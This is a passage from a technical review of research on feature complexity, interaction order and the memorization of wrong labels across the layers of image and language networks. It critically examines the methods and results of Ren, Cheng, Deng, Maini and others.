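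Distilling a ResNet-32 by the same kind of imitation produced complex components that were more reliable and less over-fitted than the original's. The noise in a complex component evidently depends on how the network learned it, as well as on its order. Compressing the ResNet-32 by removing weights and storing the rest less precisely hardly changed the mix of components or their reliability, but it made the simple components less effective and more over-fitted.

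Ren and colleagues predicted a network's accuracy from eight numbers, the shares of reliable and unreliable components in each of four bands of complexity. On CIFAR-10, they fitted a linear formula to 20 networks, tested it on 5 others and repeated this 1,000 times. The mean error was 2.73 percentage points, for networks whose accuracy ranged from 28.73% to 72.83%. For birds and dogs, they had 12 networks each and fitted the formula to 11 of them. The errors were 5.66 points for birds and 3.26 for dogs.

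A much cruder method predicts accuracy better than the formula does, so this result is weaker evidence of a link between complexity and performance than it seems. The 25 CIFAR-10 networks were five architectures, each trained on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 images, and networks trained on the same number of images had similar accuracies. Predicting each network's accuracy as the average of the other four networks trained on the same number of images gives a mean error of about 1.3 points. The formula may have done little more than recover the size of the training set from the reliability scores.

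### Components that should be zero

The deepest network Ren and colleagues studied, ResNet-44, has 43 nonlinear steps before the output of its last block, so none of its components can have an order above 43. The component labelled 97 covers orders 50 to 97, so it should be zero in every network in the study. In VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, the components labelled 25 and 49 should also be zero. Yet the pictures and charts include components up to 97.

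Ren and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't find the best possible disentangler, so a disentangler as deep as the target network can't fully reproduce that network's feature, and deeper ones continue to recover the remainder. They therefore treat the results as relative distributions for comparing networks fairly, not as an exact decomposition.

That is reasonable for comparing networks, but it weakens the interpretation of the pictures. The complex components are at least partly differences between two imperfect copies of the same feature. Subtracting a blurred copy of a photograph from a slightly sharper one leaves edges, texture and grain, whatever the photograph shows. Similarly, one would expect the complex components to show "detailed shape and noises" even if the network's own complex computations were perfectly clean.

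As a control, one could train two disentanglers of equal depth from different starting weights and subtract one from the other to see how much this matters. Ideally the difference would be zero, so anything visible in it would come from training. According to the reader's notes, the conference version starts each deeper disentangler with the weights of the shallower one. This should reduce accidental differences between them, but it doesn't make the shallower copy more complete.

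The layer pictured also varies. The pictures in the preprint's appendix show the tenth of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, which Ren and colleagues chose for better visualization, and the conference version apparently uses the same layer. The observation therefore doesn't depend entirely on the last convolutional layer. But they never compare the components of early, middle and late layers in one network, and no independent replication seems to do so either.

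### From complexity order to depth

According to the reader's notes on the conference version, Ren and colleagues found that components with a complexity order of about half the network's depth were usually more effective than the others. In a ResNet-44, that would be an order of about 22. This finding could easily be mistaken for a recommendation to use layer 22, and it may have encouraged the choice of middle layers.

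The finding concerns components of a late layer's feature that need 22 nonlinear steps to compute. If the network computes them as directly as possible, they could be complete at layer 22, but it might complete them later, since nothing in training requires the most direct computation. Ren and colleagues measured these components at the last layer, where they are still present, so stopping at layer 22 has an advantage only if the later layers add something harmful. Testing that would require decomposing several layers of the same network and comparing how much of each layer's feature is ineffective or unreliable.

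Liang and colleagues even associate noise with a lack of depth in one remark. They had to penalize the more complex parts of the reconstruction 80 times as heavily for AlexNet, the shallowest network in their study, as for the other networks, because they considered AlexNet's features particularly noisy. This compares whole networks, not layers, so it also doesn't show how noise varies across the layers of one network.

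Fel and colleagues use a measure that connects complexity to depth more directly, because it refers to the network's own layers. For a direction *z* in the second-to-last layer of a network with *n* layers, the complexity is

*K*(*z*, *x*) = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ *I*_V(*f*ₗ(*x*) → *z*),

where *I*_V is the information about *z* that a linear probe can extract from layer *l*. If we count a perfect reading as 1, a colour detector that a probe can read at all ten of ten layers has a complexity of 0, and a feature that becomes readable only at the tenth has a complexity of 0.9. The score assumes that every layer presents its information in the form that suits a linear probe best. When a layer holds something in a form that a linear probe can't read, as in the XOR example, the score overstates the complexity.

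Fel and colleagues' results don't match "general shape" very well, since shapes and curves were among the complex features. The two papers may be describing different things. Ren and colleagues show where in a picture a component is active, and a smooth patch of activity over a bird can look like its outline. Fel and colleagues generate images that strongly activate a direction, which shows what content it responds to. They also relied on visual judgement of 30 groups of features selected from 150.

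Fel and colleagues also followed the same network through training. Simple features dominated early in training and complex ones emerged gradually, but the features that mattered most for the network's decisions became readable at earlier and earlier layers, a process they compare to sedimentation. This finding gives some support to the hope that an earlier layer already contains much of what the task needs. How early that layer is depends on the feature and on how long the network has trained, so the finding doesn't specifically favor the middle layers.

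### Disagreement about what is simple

Later researchers haven't settled on either measure. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) finds no consensus on what "simple" means. A feature may count as simple if it varies slowly across the image, if a model with few parameters can learn it, if a linear probe can decode it before training, or if it depends on only a few directions in the input. Others use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a result. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a measure for functions with derivatives up to order *d*. It multiplies *d* by the highest derivative's share of the total size of all the derivatives, so a constant function scores 0. Interaction order is another candidate.

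These definitions can rank the same feature differently. A fine checkerboard changes rapidly across the image, so it is complex by the frequency standard, but a short program can draw it. The claim that simple components are more general could therefore be true under one definition and false under another.

*Sometimes less is more* also adopts a distinction from earlier work between predictivity, which is how strongly a feature correlates with the label, and availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use the feature. The popular claim blurs this distinction. Ordering features by complexity is closer to ordering them by availability, but whether a component is worth keeping depends more on its predictivity.

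A network can ignore a feature that fully predicts the label. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which every example joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. The networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph didn't change their answers. The photograph was the complex feature, but it wasn't noise, since it predicted the label and none of the labels were wrong or random. If a method had discarded it as noise, the network would have failed on examples without the digit.

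The preference for simple features can also make a network less reliable. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) discusses results in which networks relied on simple features even when complex ones predicted the label better. In its own experiments, networks learned either from a few low-frequency components of the images, which are patterns that change gradually across the image, or from many high-frequency ones. The low-frequency patterns correlated strongly with the labels, so the networks could use them as a shortcut. Such a shortcut is simple and works well on the training data, but it can fail on images from another source.

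The amount of complexity worth keeping may depend on the amount of training data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) compares trained networks with an ideal compressor, which minimizes the bits needed to describe a model plus the bits needed to correct its errors on the training labels. If a complex feature takes 1,000 extra bits to describe and saves a tenth of a bit per example, it reduces the total only when there are more than 10,000 examples. With fewer, the compressor uses a simpler feature. As the data increases, the ideal compressor switches abruptly from one feature to another, but the real networks in the paper's experiments moved gradually. Ren and colleagues found only slightly more complex features in networks trained on more images, but they compared training sets of just 200 to 5,000 images. A cut-off such as order 7 could therefore remove mostly noise from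 a network trained on little data but useful detail from one trained on much more.

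## Tracking interactions between inputs through the layers

Ren and colleagues did not compare the layers of one network, but Cheng and colleagues, from the same research group, did so for interaction order. They tracked the joint effects of patches from layer to layer and found that the middle layers of several networks contain a surplus of these effects, which the later layers remove.

### Joint effects of patches

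The method hides some patches, usually by replacing them with an average colour, and records a score for the correct label. The score is the log odds, log [*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability the network gives to that label. For a set *S* of patches, the AND interaction is

*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) *v*(*T*),

where the sum runs over every subset *T* of *S*, including the empty set and *S* itself, and *v*(*T*) is the score when only the patches in *T* are visible.

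Suppose a network that recognizes dogs gives a score of 0 when neither the eye nor the nose is visible, 1 for the eye alone, 1 for the nose alone and 5 for both. The joint effect is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3, which is the part of the score that appears only when both are visible. Adding the mouth to the set doubles the number of scores in the sum from four to eight.

Whichever patches are hidden, the effects of all subsets of the visible patches add up exactly to the score. This identity, which the group calls universal matching, holds for any function, even a table of random numbers, because it only rewrites 2ⁿ scores as 2ⁿ effects. It therefore doesn't support the view that interactions are the network's basic patterns of inference, although the group treats it as support. The evidence for that view is that most of the effects are close to zero.

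An OR interaction contributes its effect when at least one patch in the set is visible. If the left eye alone gives a score of 1, the right eye alone gives 1 and both together still give 1, describing these scores takes three AND effects (1, 1 and −1) but only one OR effect of 1. Cheng and colleagues split every score into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimizes the total absolute size of the effects. This favors short descriptions, which accounts for some of the sparsity the method finds, though many functions have no short description.

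They tested this on VGG-11, ResNet-20 and a plain seven-layer network, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small photographs (CIFAR-10). An interaction counted as salient if its effect was more than 5% of the largest effect. At the output, about 21.8 of 2,048 possible interactions were salient in each MNIST image, and about 45.6 of 8,192 in each CIFAR-10 image.

### From the output to the hidden layers

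A hidden layer outputs many numbers instead of a single score, so Cheng and colleagues train a linear probe on each layer to do the network's task. They hide patches of the input, run the frozen layers and use the probe's log odds as the score. Because small errors in the score can change the interactions a lot, they subtract a learned correction from each score. The correction is limited to 4% of the difference between the scores for the full image and the fully hidden one. Changing the limit to 3% or 5% made almost no difference for ResNet-20.

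They compare each layer's interactions with those at the output, one order at a time. If the same set of patches is salient in both places and its effects have the same sign, the smaller of the two effects counts as overlap. Whatever else the layer holds is "forgotten", and whatever else the output holds is "new". An invented example with three pairs of patches shows the bookkeeping:

| Pair of patches | Effect at a middle layer | Effect at the output | Overlap | Forgotten | New |
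|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye and nose | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Eye and grass | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ear and nose | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Completeness is the overlap divided by the total strength at the output, here 3/5 = 0.6. It measures how much of the final result the layer already has. Redundancy is the forgotten strength divided by the layer's own total, here 2/5 = 0.4.

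### A surplus that rises and falls

In most of the networks, completeness began to rise in the early layers, and the middle layers already contained most of the interactions that the output would use. Redundancy rose and then fell. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the later layers mainly remove surplus interactions. If surplus interactions count as noise, this contradicts the idea that noise keeps growing toward the output.

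The networks varied considerably. In ResNet-20, the late layers mainly dropped high-order interactions. The pattern is clearest in BERT and DistilBERT, language models that Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned to classify sentences as positive or negative. Their early layers held hardly any of the final interactions, their middle layers acquired them along with a large surplus, and their last layers dropped the surplus, most of it high-order. But on CIFAR-10, VGG-11 and the seven-layer network gradually acquired the final interactions without producing a surplus. The seven-layer network behaved similarly on two tabular datasets. Networks trained on the same images can therefore differ in whether their middle layers contain a surplus.

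Part of the fall in redundancy also follows from the definition. The output layer is compared with itself, so redundancy there is zero whatever the network has learned. Any rise must therefore be followed by a fall, and only the rise, the timing and the size of the fall are informative. The definition also excludes noise that survives to the output. If a network has memorized wrong labels, the interactions behind those answers are present at the output and count as part of the target.

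Total strength is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a comparison with the output. ResNet-20's late layers dropped high-order interactions without adding new ones, so the total strength of those interactions must have fallen. But probes on early layers had fewer high-order interactions than probes on later layers, and interactions of extremely high order appeared only in late layers, where they were unstable. So high-order interactions seem to build up over the first part of these networks and, in some of them, decline over the last part.

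The network may never have used an interaction that is counted as "forgotten". A linear probe on a middle layer has to classify pictures from unfinished features, and it may combine the eye with the grass even though the rest of the network never would. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can use patterns the network doesn't use, but they interpret the difference as redundant content in the layer. The probe itself may have introduced some of it. Likewise, a "new" interaction needn't be new information, since a later layer may only have made existing information readable by the probe, as in the XOR example.

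### For or against the middle

One argument for using middle layers is that they already hold most of the useful interactions, mixed with a surplus that a separation method could remove, so such a method could help most there. The argument against is that the later layers would remove this surplus anyway, so stopping at a middle layer creates unnecessary work. If accuracy on the original task is the only goal, the argument against middle layers is stronger.

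Neither argument helps much with privacy. The score measures support for the correct label, so patches that reveal a person's identity without affecting the smile score have zero effect at every layer. Identity could be fully readable at the output of the last hidden layer even if redundancy there were close to zero. One could repeat the tracking with an identity probe instead of the task probe, but Cheng and colleagues tracked only the networks' own tasks.

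### Why low orders look more dependable

Cheng and colleagues also compared interactions of different orders. They extracted the salient interactions from two networks trained for the same task and, for each order, divided the number salient in both networks by the number salient in either. This ratio was higher for low-order interactions. Low-order interactions were also more stable in the noise test, which used random values with a standard deviation of 0.02 and measured stability as the average of an interaction's effect divided by its standard deviation.

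Both tests used one layer per network, such as the fourth of seven linear layers, the sixth of nine residual blocks or the eighth of BERT's twelve layers. The paper describes these layers as close to the output, although they are roughly 57% to 67% of the way through the network. Because the results compare simple and complex interactions at only one depth, they don't show which depth is more dependable.

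Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, looked at new data instead of new networks. They averaged each interaction's effect over a class's training pictures and, separately, over its test pictures. The two averages were more similar for low-order interactions than for high-order ones. They also trained image networks with 0 to 30% wrong labels, and those trained with more wrong labels had stronger high-order interactions. This is probably the most direct link between interaction order and memorization, but the interactions were measured on the whole network's output, so the result doesn't show which layers did the memorizing.

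Zhou and colleagues explain the instability by treating a joint effect as a product with one factor per patch. Suppose noise gives each factor a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.04. An interaction of order 1 then has a variance of 0.04, while the product of ten independent factors has the same mean but a variance of 1.04¹⁰ − 1, or about 0.48. The variance grows roughly exponentially with order, which matched their measurements with random noise. They also found that adversarial perturbations reversed the direction of high-order effects more often than low-order ones.

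However, the low-order interactions a network learns can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues trained a small network on a function of ten on-off inputs that contained a single AND interaction. The network learned the interaction directly if it was of low order. But if it was of high order, the network first learned a mixture of low-order interactions that weren't in the function, then moved to higher orders and gradually removed the mistaken ones. In that case, stopping training early and keeping only the low-order interactions would have kept the mistakes.

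### How much comes from the arithmetic

An interaction of order *m* adds and subtracts 2ᵐ scores. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation *σ*, the interaction's error has standard deviation 2^(*m*/2)*σ*. That is 2*σ* for a pair of patches, 8*σ* for six patches and 32*σ* for ten. High-order interactions would therefore look noisier and less reproducible even if the network encoded simple and complex patterns equally reliably.

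*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), from the same group, applies the method to fine-tuning language models. It notes that a small error in the output can significantly change the extracted interactions, especially at high orders. The learned corrections are meant to absorb such errors.

Cheng and colleagues also address a related objection, that high-order interactions cover more patches and so take in more noise. They divided the size of the noise in an interaction's patches by the size of the original pixel values there, and the median ratio was about the same at every order. This addresses noise in the network's input, but not errors in its output scores, which the formula adds up.

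The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, which helps the paper's case. In the stability test, all the hidden versions of a picture share the same random noise, and any shift that affects all their scores equally cancels out in the sum. The error therefore probably grows more slowly than 2^(*m*/2). The comparison between layers is also affected, though less so because it compares each order with itself. When a weak probe barely distinguishes the full picture from the hidden one, errors of the same size are larger relative to its effects, and some of them may be counted as surplus interactions.

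Two networks can also share salient interactions by chance. Twelve patches form 66 pairs. If 20 salient pairs are chosen at random for each network, the networks will share about 6, and the ratio of shared pairs to all salient pairs will be about 0.18. With only 3 salient pairs each, the ratio will be about 0.02. An order with many salient interactions will therefore show more overlap than an order with few, even between networks that have nothing in common.

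Cheng and colleagues partly correct for chance overlap by noting that there are as many possible sets of *m* patches as of *n* − *m* patches, so with twelve patches, orders 2 and 10 both have 66 candidates. But they don't adjust for how many of those candidates are salient. Since they also found that low-order interactions are stronger, more of them presumably pass the threshold, and some of the higher overlap at low orders is due to chance. Reporting the overlap as a multiple of the chance level would show how much of the difference chance explains.

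### Hidden patches and chosen patches

The size of an interaction also depends on what replaces a hidden patch. If a network multiplies two inputs, 2 and 3, and *b* replaces any hidden input, their interaction is (2 − *b*)(3 − *b*). This is 6 when *b* = 0, 2 when *b* = 1, and 0 when *b* = 2, although the network and the inputs stay the same. Cheng and colleagues mention research showing that replacing parts of an image can bias a network's predictions, and a proposed method for learning better replacement values. In their experiments, they used averages for images and a special mask symbol for text.

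*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) approximates such effects in networks that classify molecules. Its estimates for single inputs agreed closely with exact calculation under all three replacement values tested (a similarity of at least 0.976, where 1 is perfect). For pairs, the similarity was about 0.87 with two of the values and 0.72 with the third. This suggests that joint effects are more sensitive than individual ones to the choice of replacement value, but the evidence is indirect because the test measured the accuracy of the approximation, not the interactions themselves.

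Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. Twelve patches require 4,096 versions of each picture at every layer, each with a different set of patches hidden, and all 64 patches of a CIFAR-10 image would require about 18 billion billion. Cheng and colleagues therefore used 30 images and chose twelve patches near the centre of each, which cover 192 of its 1,024 pixels. For MNIST they used ten patches in each of 100 images, and for text they used 50 sentences of ten words. Any joint effect of the chosen patches and the others appears, if at all, as an effect of the chosen patches alone, so its order is too low.

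The order also depends on patch size. Cutting each patch into four would raise the order of the interaction between eye and nose from 2 to 8, if the network needed every piece. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a small ball and a large ball, which are equally simple to a person. The large ball covers more pixels, so recognizing it involves a higher-order interaction. A coarse outline that spans the whole picture is also high-order, even though Ren and colleagues associated this kind of "general shape" with simple components.

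### Middle orders are not middle layers

In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), from the same group, reported that networks encode strong interactions of low and high order but few of middle order. They called this a representation bottleneck and found it throughout training, both in several image networks and in networks trained on tabular data. The result is easy to misapply because "middle" refers here to the order of the interactions, not to the position of the layers.

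Here "order" has a different meaning. Deng and colleagues take a pair of patches, make *m* other patches visible as context, and calculate the pair's joint effect. They then average over all possible contexts of that size:

*I*⁽ᵐ⁾(*i*, *j*) = average over |*S*| = *m* of [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*, *j*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) + *v*(*S*)].

If the eye and the nose have a joint effect of 3 and nothing else influences it, Deng and colleagues' measure is 3 at every order, from no context to full context. Cheng and colleagues' definition assigns the same effect to order 2 alone. A high value of Deng and colleagues' measure at high order therefore does not prove that many patches have to act together.

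Averaging also helps to explain the bottleneck. With twelve patches, ten are available as context. There is one way to show none of them and one way to show all ten, but there are 252 ways to show five. If the pair's effect varies from one context to another, positive and negative values cancel in the average over 252 contexts. Deng and colleagues' explanation of why networks learn so little at middle orders has the same structure. They assume that the training signals for a pair average to zero across contexts and derive a learning strength proportional to

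(*n* − *m* − 1) / √C(*n* − 2, *m*),

where C(*n* − 2, *m*) is the number of contexts. For twelve patches, this is about 29 times smaller at order 5 than at order 0, and 11 times smaller at order 10.

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a longer study by the same researchers, found the same U-shaped curve in image transformers, language models and networks for 3D shapes. To match the measured curves, the researchers used a patch count in the formula that was much smaller than the real one, because they argue that a network's features are highly redundant. With the 256 patches of the original image experiments, the formula would predict almost zero in the middle of the curve. The theory explains the general shape, but the close match comes partly from fitting.

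Zhou and colleagues, who count sets of patches, found more salient interactions at middle orders than at low or high ones. They say this doesn't conflict with the bottleneck because the two papers use different kinds of interaction. That seems right, and there are also more possible sets of middle size. Both results describe the output of a whole network, so a shortage of middle-order interactions there isn't evidence for or against separating features in the middle layers.

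In the 2025 study, Deng and colleagues also added terms to the training objective that encourage or suppress interactions within a chosen range of orders. On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test losses was 0.384 for an AlexNet trained to avoid high orders, 0.580 for a normally trained one, and 0.761 for one trained to avoid low orders. On adversarially perturbed census data, a five-layer network was right 42.40% of the time with high orders suppressed, 38.22% with normal training, and 7.31% with low orders suppressed.

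This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the orders and observed the effect. However, the network that avoided high orders fitted its training data less closely, and the different versions had surprisingly similar test accuracies. Networks with high orders suppressed also made little use of an object's overall layout. They did about as well when random parts of the picture were covered as when only the edges were, whereas the networks that relied on high orders did much better with the centre intact. Discarding high-order interactions as noise would therefore also discard information about the overall layout.

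### Later work on noise and order

The group later revised the idea that interactions become steadily less dependable as their order rises. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that interactions that generalize are mostly of low order, while those that don't are mostly of medium order, with few of low or high order. In image networks and a BERT model, low-order interactions dominated until the test loss began to diverge from the training loss. The interactions that emerged after that point, during over-fitting, were mostly of medium order.

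Error alone would produce much the same shape. With ten patches, there are 10 sets of order 1, 210 of order 6 and 1 of order 10. If the error of each interaction grows as 2^(*m*/2), the total error is about 14*σ* at order 1, 1,680*σ* at order 6 and 32*σ* at order 10. The group similarly notes that one can derive the shape by treating the new interactions as random noise on most training examples. So the shape fits the idea that over-fitting adds noise, but it doesn't show that a network tends to learn medium-sized patterns when it memorizes.

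Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, extended the measurements to language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models. The 100 strongest interactions reproduced nearly all the variation in the scores across 1,024 versions of each text or image with different parts hidden. In a network that detects eyeglasses in CelebA portraits, a list of 100 interactions between nine parts of the face covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in each portrait. These results are good evidence that the descriptions are compact and recur across similar pictures. Zhang, Ren and Lou acknowledge that AND and OR interactions are not the only way to represent what a network computes.

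Zhang, Ren and Lou also trained two copies of VGG-16 on separate halves of an image collection and checked which interactions of one copy reappeared in the other. The copies shared more than 70% of the interaction strength at order 1 and 32.75% at order 6. Chance could account for more of the first figure than of the second. If 8 of the 10 single patches are salient in the second copy, a random patch has an 80% chance of being among them. There are 210 sets of six patches, so even if 20 are salient, the chance for a random set is below 10%. Requiring effects to have the same sign lowers both chances, but the high-order interactions may be more reproducible than the raw percentages suggest.

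Nearly all of this research comes from one group, and independent researchers don't seem to have repeated or specifically criticized the layer-by-layer results. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, 2024), from UC Berkeley, supports the underlying measure. It calculates the same AND effects under their mathematical name, the Möbius transform. In several examples, a short list of these effects described a function up to twice as faithfully as the same number of Shapley values or similar scores for single inputs. This is a reason to take interactions seriously as descriptions, whichever layer they come from.

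In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) examined "confusing samples", the training examples on which a network develops complex, mutually cancelling interactions when it over-fits. Only a minority of examples were confusing, and two networks with similar accuracy usually had entirely different ones. Random differences between the networks' early layers largely determined which examples these were, while the late layers and the architecture mattered much less. Interactions that look like noise at the output can therefore originate near the input, and cutting off the last layers wouldn't remove the cause.

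## Which layers memorize wrong labels

Random differences between early layers may determine which examples a network over-fits, but that doesn't show which layers memorize them. To find out, researchers give some or all of the training examples random labels, train the network until it reproduces those labels, and then look for the layers responsible.

### Planting the noise

A network can reproduce a deliberately wrong label, such as "smiling" for a frowning face, only by memorizing that picture. Because the researchers know which labels they changed, they can track the wrong label and the true one separately through the layers.

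A more general definition, due to Vitaly Feldman, also covers unusual examples with correct labels. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, give it as

mem = Pr[*f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ] − Pr[*f*′(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ],

where *f* is a network trained on all the examples and *f*′ is one trained without example *i*. Suppose 99% of the networks trained with the frowning face answer "smiling" for it, and only 4% of those trained without it do. The score is then 0.95. Measuring it means training many networks, which is why most studies plant wrong labels instead.

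The amount of noise differs a great deal between studies, from 5% of the labels to all of them. With a little noise, the network still learns the task and memorizes the exceptions. With entirely random labels there is no task left to learn. (If the new labels come from all ten classes, about a tenth of them will still be right by luck.)

### The early view

Two papers from 2021 located memorization in the last few layers. Baldock and colleagues introduced the "prediction depth" of an example. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the earliest layer from which a nearest-neighbour probe can predict the example's label. The probe finds the training images with the most similar features at that layer and predicts their most common label. Mislabelled images had a late prediction depth, and Baldock and colleagues concluded that "early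 layers generalize while later layers memorize".

Part of this result comes from how the probe works. In an early layer, the nearest neighbours of a dog labelled "truck" are pictures that look like it, and if only a tenth of all labels are wrong, nearly all of those neighbours will have correct labels. The probe can predict "truck" only after the network has moved the dog's representation close to those of trucks. Prediction depth marks the layer where this move is complete, which may be well after the layer where it began.

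Stephenson and colleagues, in the other 2021 paper, studied the geometry of the features and reported that memorization appears abruptly, in late layers and late in training. They also tried rewinding, which means resetting some layers' weights to their values from earlier in training. Later papers give contradictory accounts of the result. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, report that rewinding the final layers reversed the memorization. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, report that rewinding the early layers restored generalization and rewinding the later ones didn't. Dankers and Titov's account fits Stephenson and colleagues' conclusion that memorization appears in late layers.

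### Random labels and altered copies

Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) provide the best support for the early view in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*. They randomized every label in CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet18 with a small extra network, the projector, on top. The ResNet18 turns the picture into a feature, called the embedding, and the projector turns the embedding into a label. They then used a nearest-neighbour probe at several depths to predict the true classes, which guessing would get right 10% of the time.

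| Layer | Before training | After training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| End of stage 1 | 36.9% | 34.3% |
| End of stage 2 | 36.4% | 33.5% |
| End of stage 3 | 36.5% | 30.4% |
| End of stage 4 | 36.2% | 14.9% |
| Embedding | 40.2% | 12.4% |

Even an untrained network keeps similar pictures fairly close together, which explains the figures in the middle column. Training on random labels barely disturbed this grouping in the early layers but nearly destroyed it in the last stage. The damage in this experiment grew with depth, as the argument for a middle layer assumes, but most of it occurred well past the middle of the network.

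The result changed when they added data augmentation, the standard practice of training on altered copies of each picture. They cropped, flipped and recoloured the pictures, and blended pairs of them along with their labels. The network still fitted all the random labels, but the probe now predicted the true class from the embedding 76.2% of the time. The same network trained on correct labels reached 83.6% without augmentation and 91.3% with it. A probe for the random labels did no better than guessing anywhere in the ResNet18 and succeeded only in the projector, where accuracy on the true classes fell sharply.

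Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity. Augmentation produces far more altered copies of the pictures than the network can memorize. When they gave each copy its own random label, the network could not fit them all in about a million training steps. Normally, though, all copies of a picture share a label, so the network needs less capacity if it learns to treat them alike, and features that ignore cropping and colour are also good for recognizing objects. The average distance between two copies of a picture, divided by the distance between different pictures, was 0.99 after training on random labels without augmentation and 0.68 with it. Normal training with augmentation gave 0.69.

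They also replaced the altered copies with different photographs, which ought to have worked better. Each of 1,000 pictures got up to 50 other photographs of the same kind of object, all with the same random label. The probe's accuracy fell back to 12.4%. These photographs had less in common than altered copies do, and there were few enough of them for the network to memorize each one. So the separation of useful content from wrong labels depends on how the network is trained, and depth alone doesn't produce it.

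The "last layers" that memorized the random labels were the projector, which the researchers had added to the ResNet18. The ResNet18 itself, including its deepest stage, stayed largely free of those labels. The best place to stop in this network to avoid memorized labels would be the embedding, where the probe's accuracy on the true classes was highest, and cutting the ResNet18 at its middle would bring no benefit.

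Even networks that generalize badly retain some information about the true classes. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained several kinds of networks with 20% to 100% of the labels shuffled. At a given layer, they used the same corrupted labels to find the main directions in which each class's features vary, then assigned each new picture to the class whose directions made the smallest angle with the picture's feature. With one exception, there was at least one layer where this probe was more accurate on test pictures than the network's own output. The largest improvement for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 119%, so the probe was right more than twice as often as the network.

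### Changing the weights one layer at a time

Maini and colleagues examined weights instead of features to test the view that late layers memorize wrong labels. They trained ResNet-9, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) on three image datasets, with 10% of the labels changed to a wrong class.

The first test compared the gradients for the clean and the mislabelled examples. The gradient gives the direction in which training should change each weight to reduce the loss. In every layer, the two gradients were about the same size, although there were nine times as many clean examples, so each mislabelled example contributed about nine times as much as a clean one, on average. The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions. While a ResNet-9 was memorizing the wrong labels, the cosine between them was below −0.75 most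 of the time, where −1 means exactly opposite. No layer stood out as the one that the wrong labels affected most.

A gradient shows how training pushes a layer but not what the layer does after training. So Maini and colleagues reset one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training and left the rest of the trained network unchanged. The networks predicted fewer than 20% of the wrong labels until about the 30th of 50 passes through the data. Resetting the last layers to a point before then had little effect, which suggests that they don't store these labels. The layers that mattered for the wrong labels were at different depths in different architectures, and they were mostly the same layers that mattered for clean examples.

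In one experiment, a single layer was reset to its random starting weights and retrained on clean examples only, with all the other layers frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network went back to giving nearly all the mislabelled examples their wrong labels, even though those examples weren't used in retraining. Each of these layers was therefore redundant for memorization, because the other layers already held the necessary information. When the wrong labels don't return, however, that doesn't prove that the reset layer had stored them, because retraining may have settled on a different solution. In one MNIST network, accuracy on the wrong labels rose above 70% while the fifth layer was being retrained, but ended below 10%.

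Retraining the last layer on clean examples is the same as fitting a linear probe to the layer before it. If that probe labels a dog "truck" after training only on correctly labelled pictures, the dog's feature must already look like a truck's. In these networks, then, the memorized label was present before the last layer, and replacing that layer with one trained on clean data would reproduce the error. This is compatible with a late prediction depth, since the feature could shift to the wrong class within the last few layers and still finish shifting a layer or two before the end.

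### Neurons reserved for memorizing

Maini and colleagues then looked for memorization in single neurons, or in whole channels for convolutional layers. For each example, they switched off the most important neuron, then the next, until the network's prediction changed. In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, this took an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled example and 15.7 for a clean one. These neurons were scattered over many layers in much the same way for both groups.

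They interpret this as memorization confined to a few neurons, but the number of neurons may partly measure how fragile an answer is. If a picture of a dog is labeled "truck", most of what the network has learned about dogs counts against that label, so a small disturbance could change the answer back to "dog", wherever the network stores the label. For a correctly labeled example, many neurons support the same answer.

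Their next experiment is more convincing because it controls where the memorizing happens. In "example-tied dropout", a fixed share of neurons in every layer is always active. Each training example also has a small set of the remaining neurons, which are active only when the network trains on that example. The network can store patterns shared by many examples in the always-active neurons and the peculiarities of one example in that example's own neurons. After training, the researchers switch off all the example-specific neurons.

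| Images | Clean training examples | Mislabelled training examples | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

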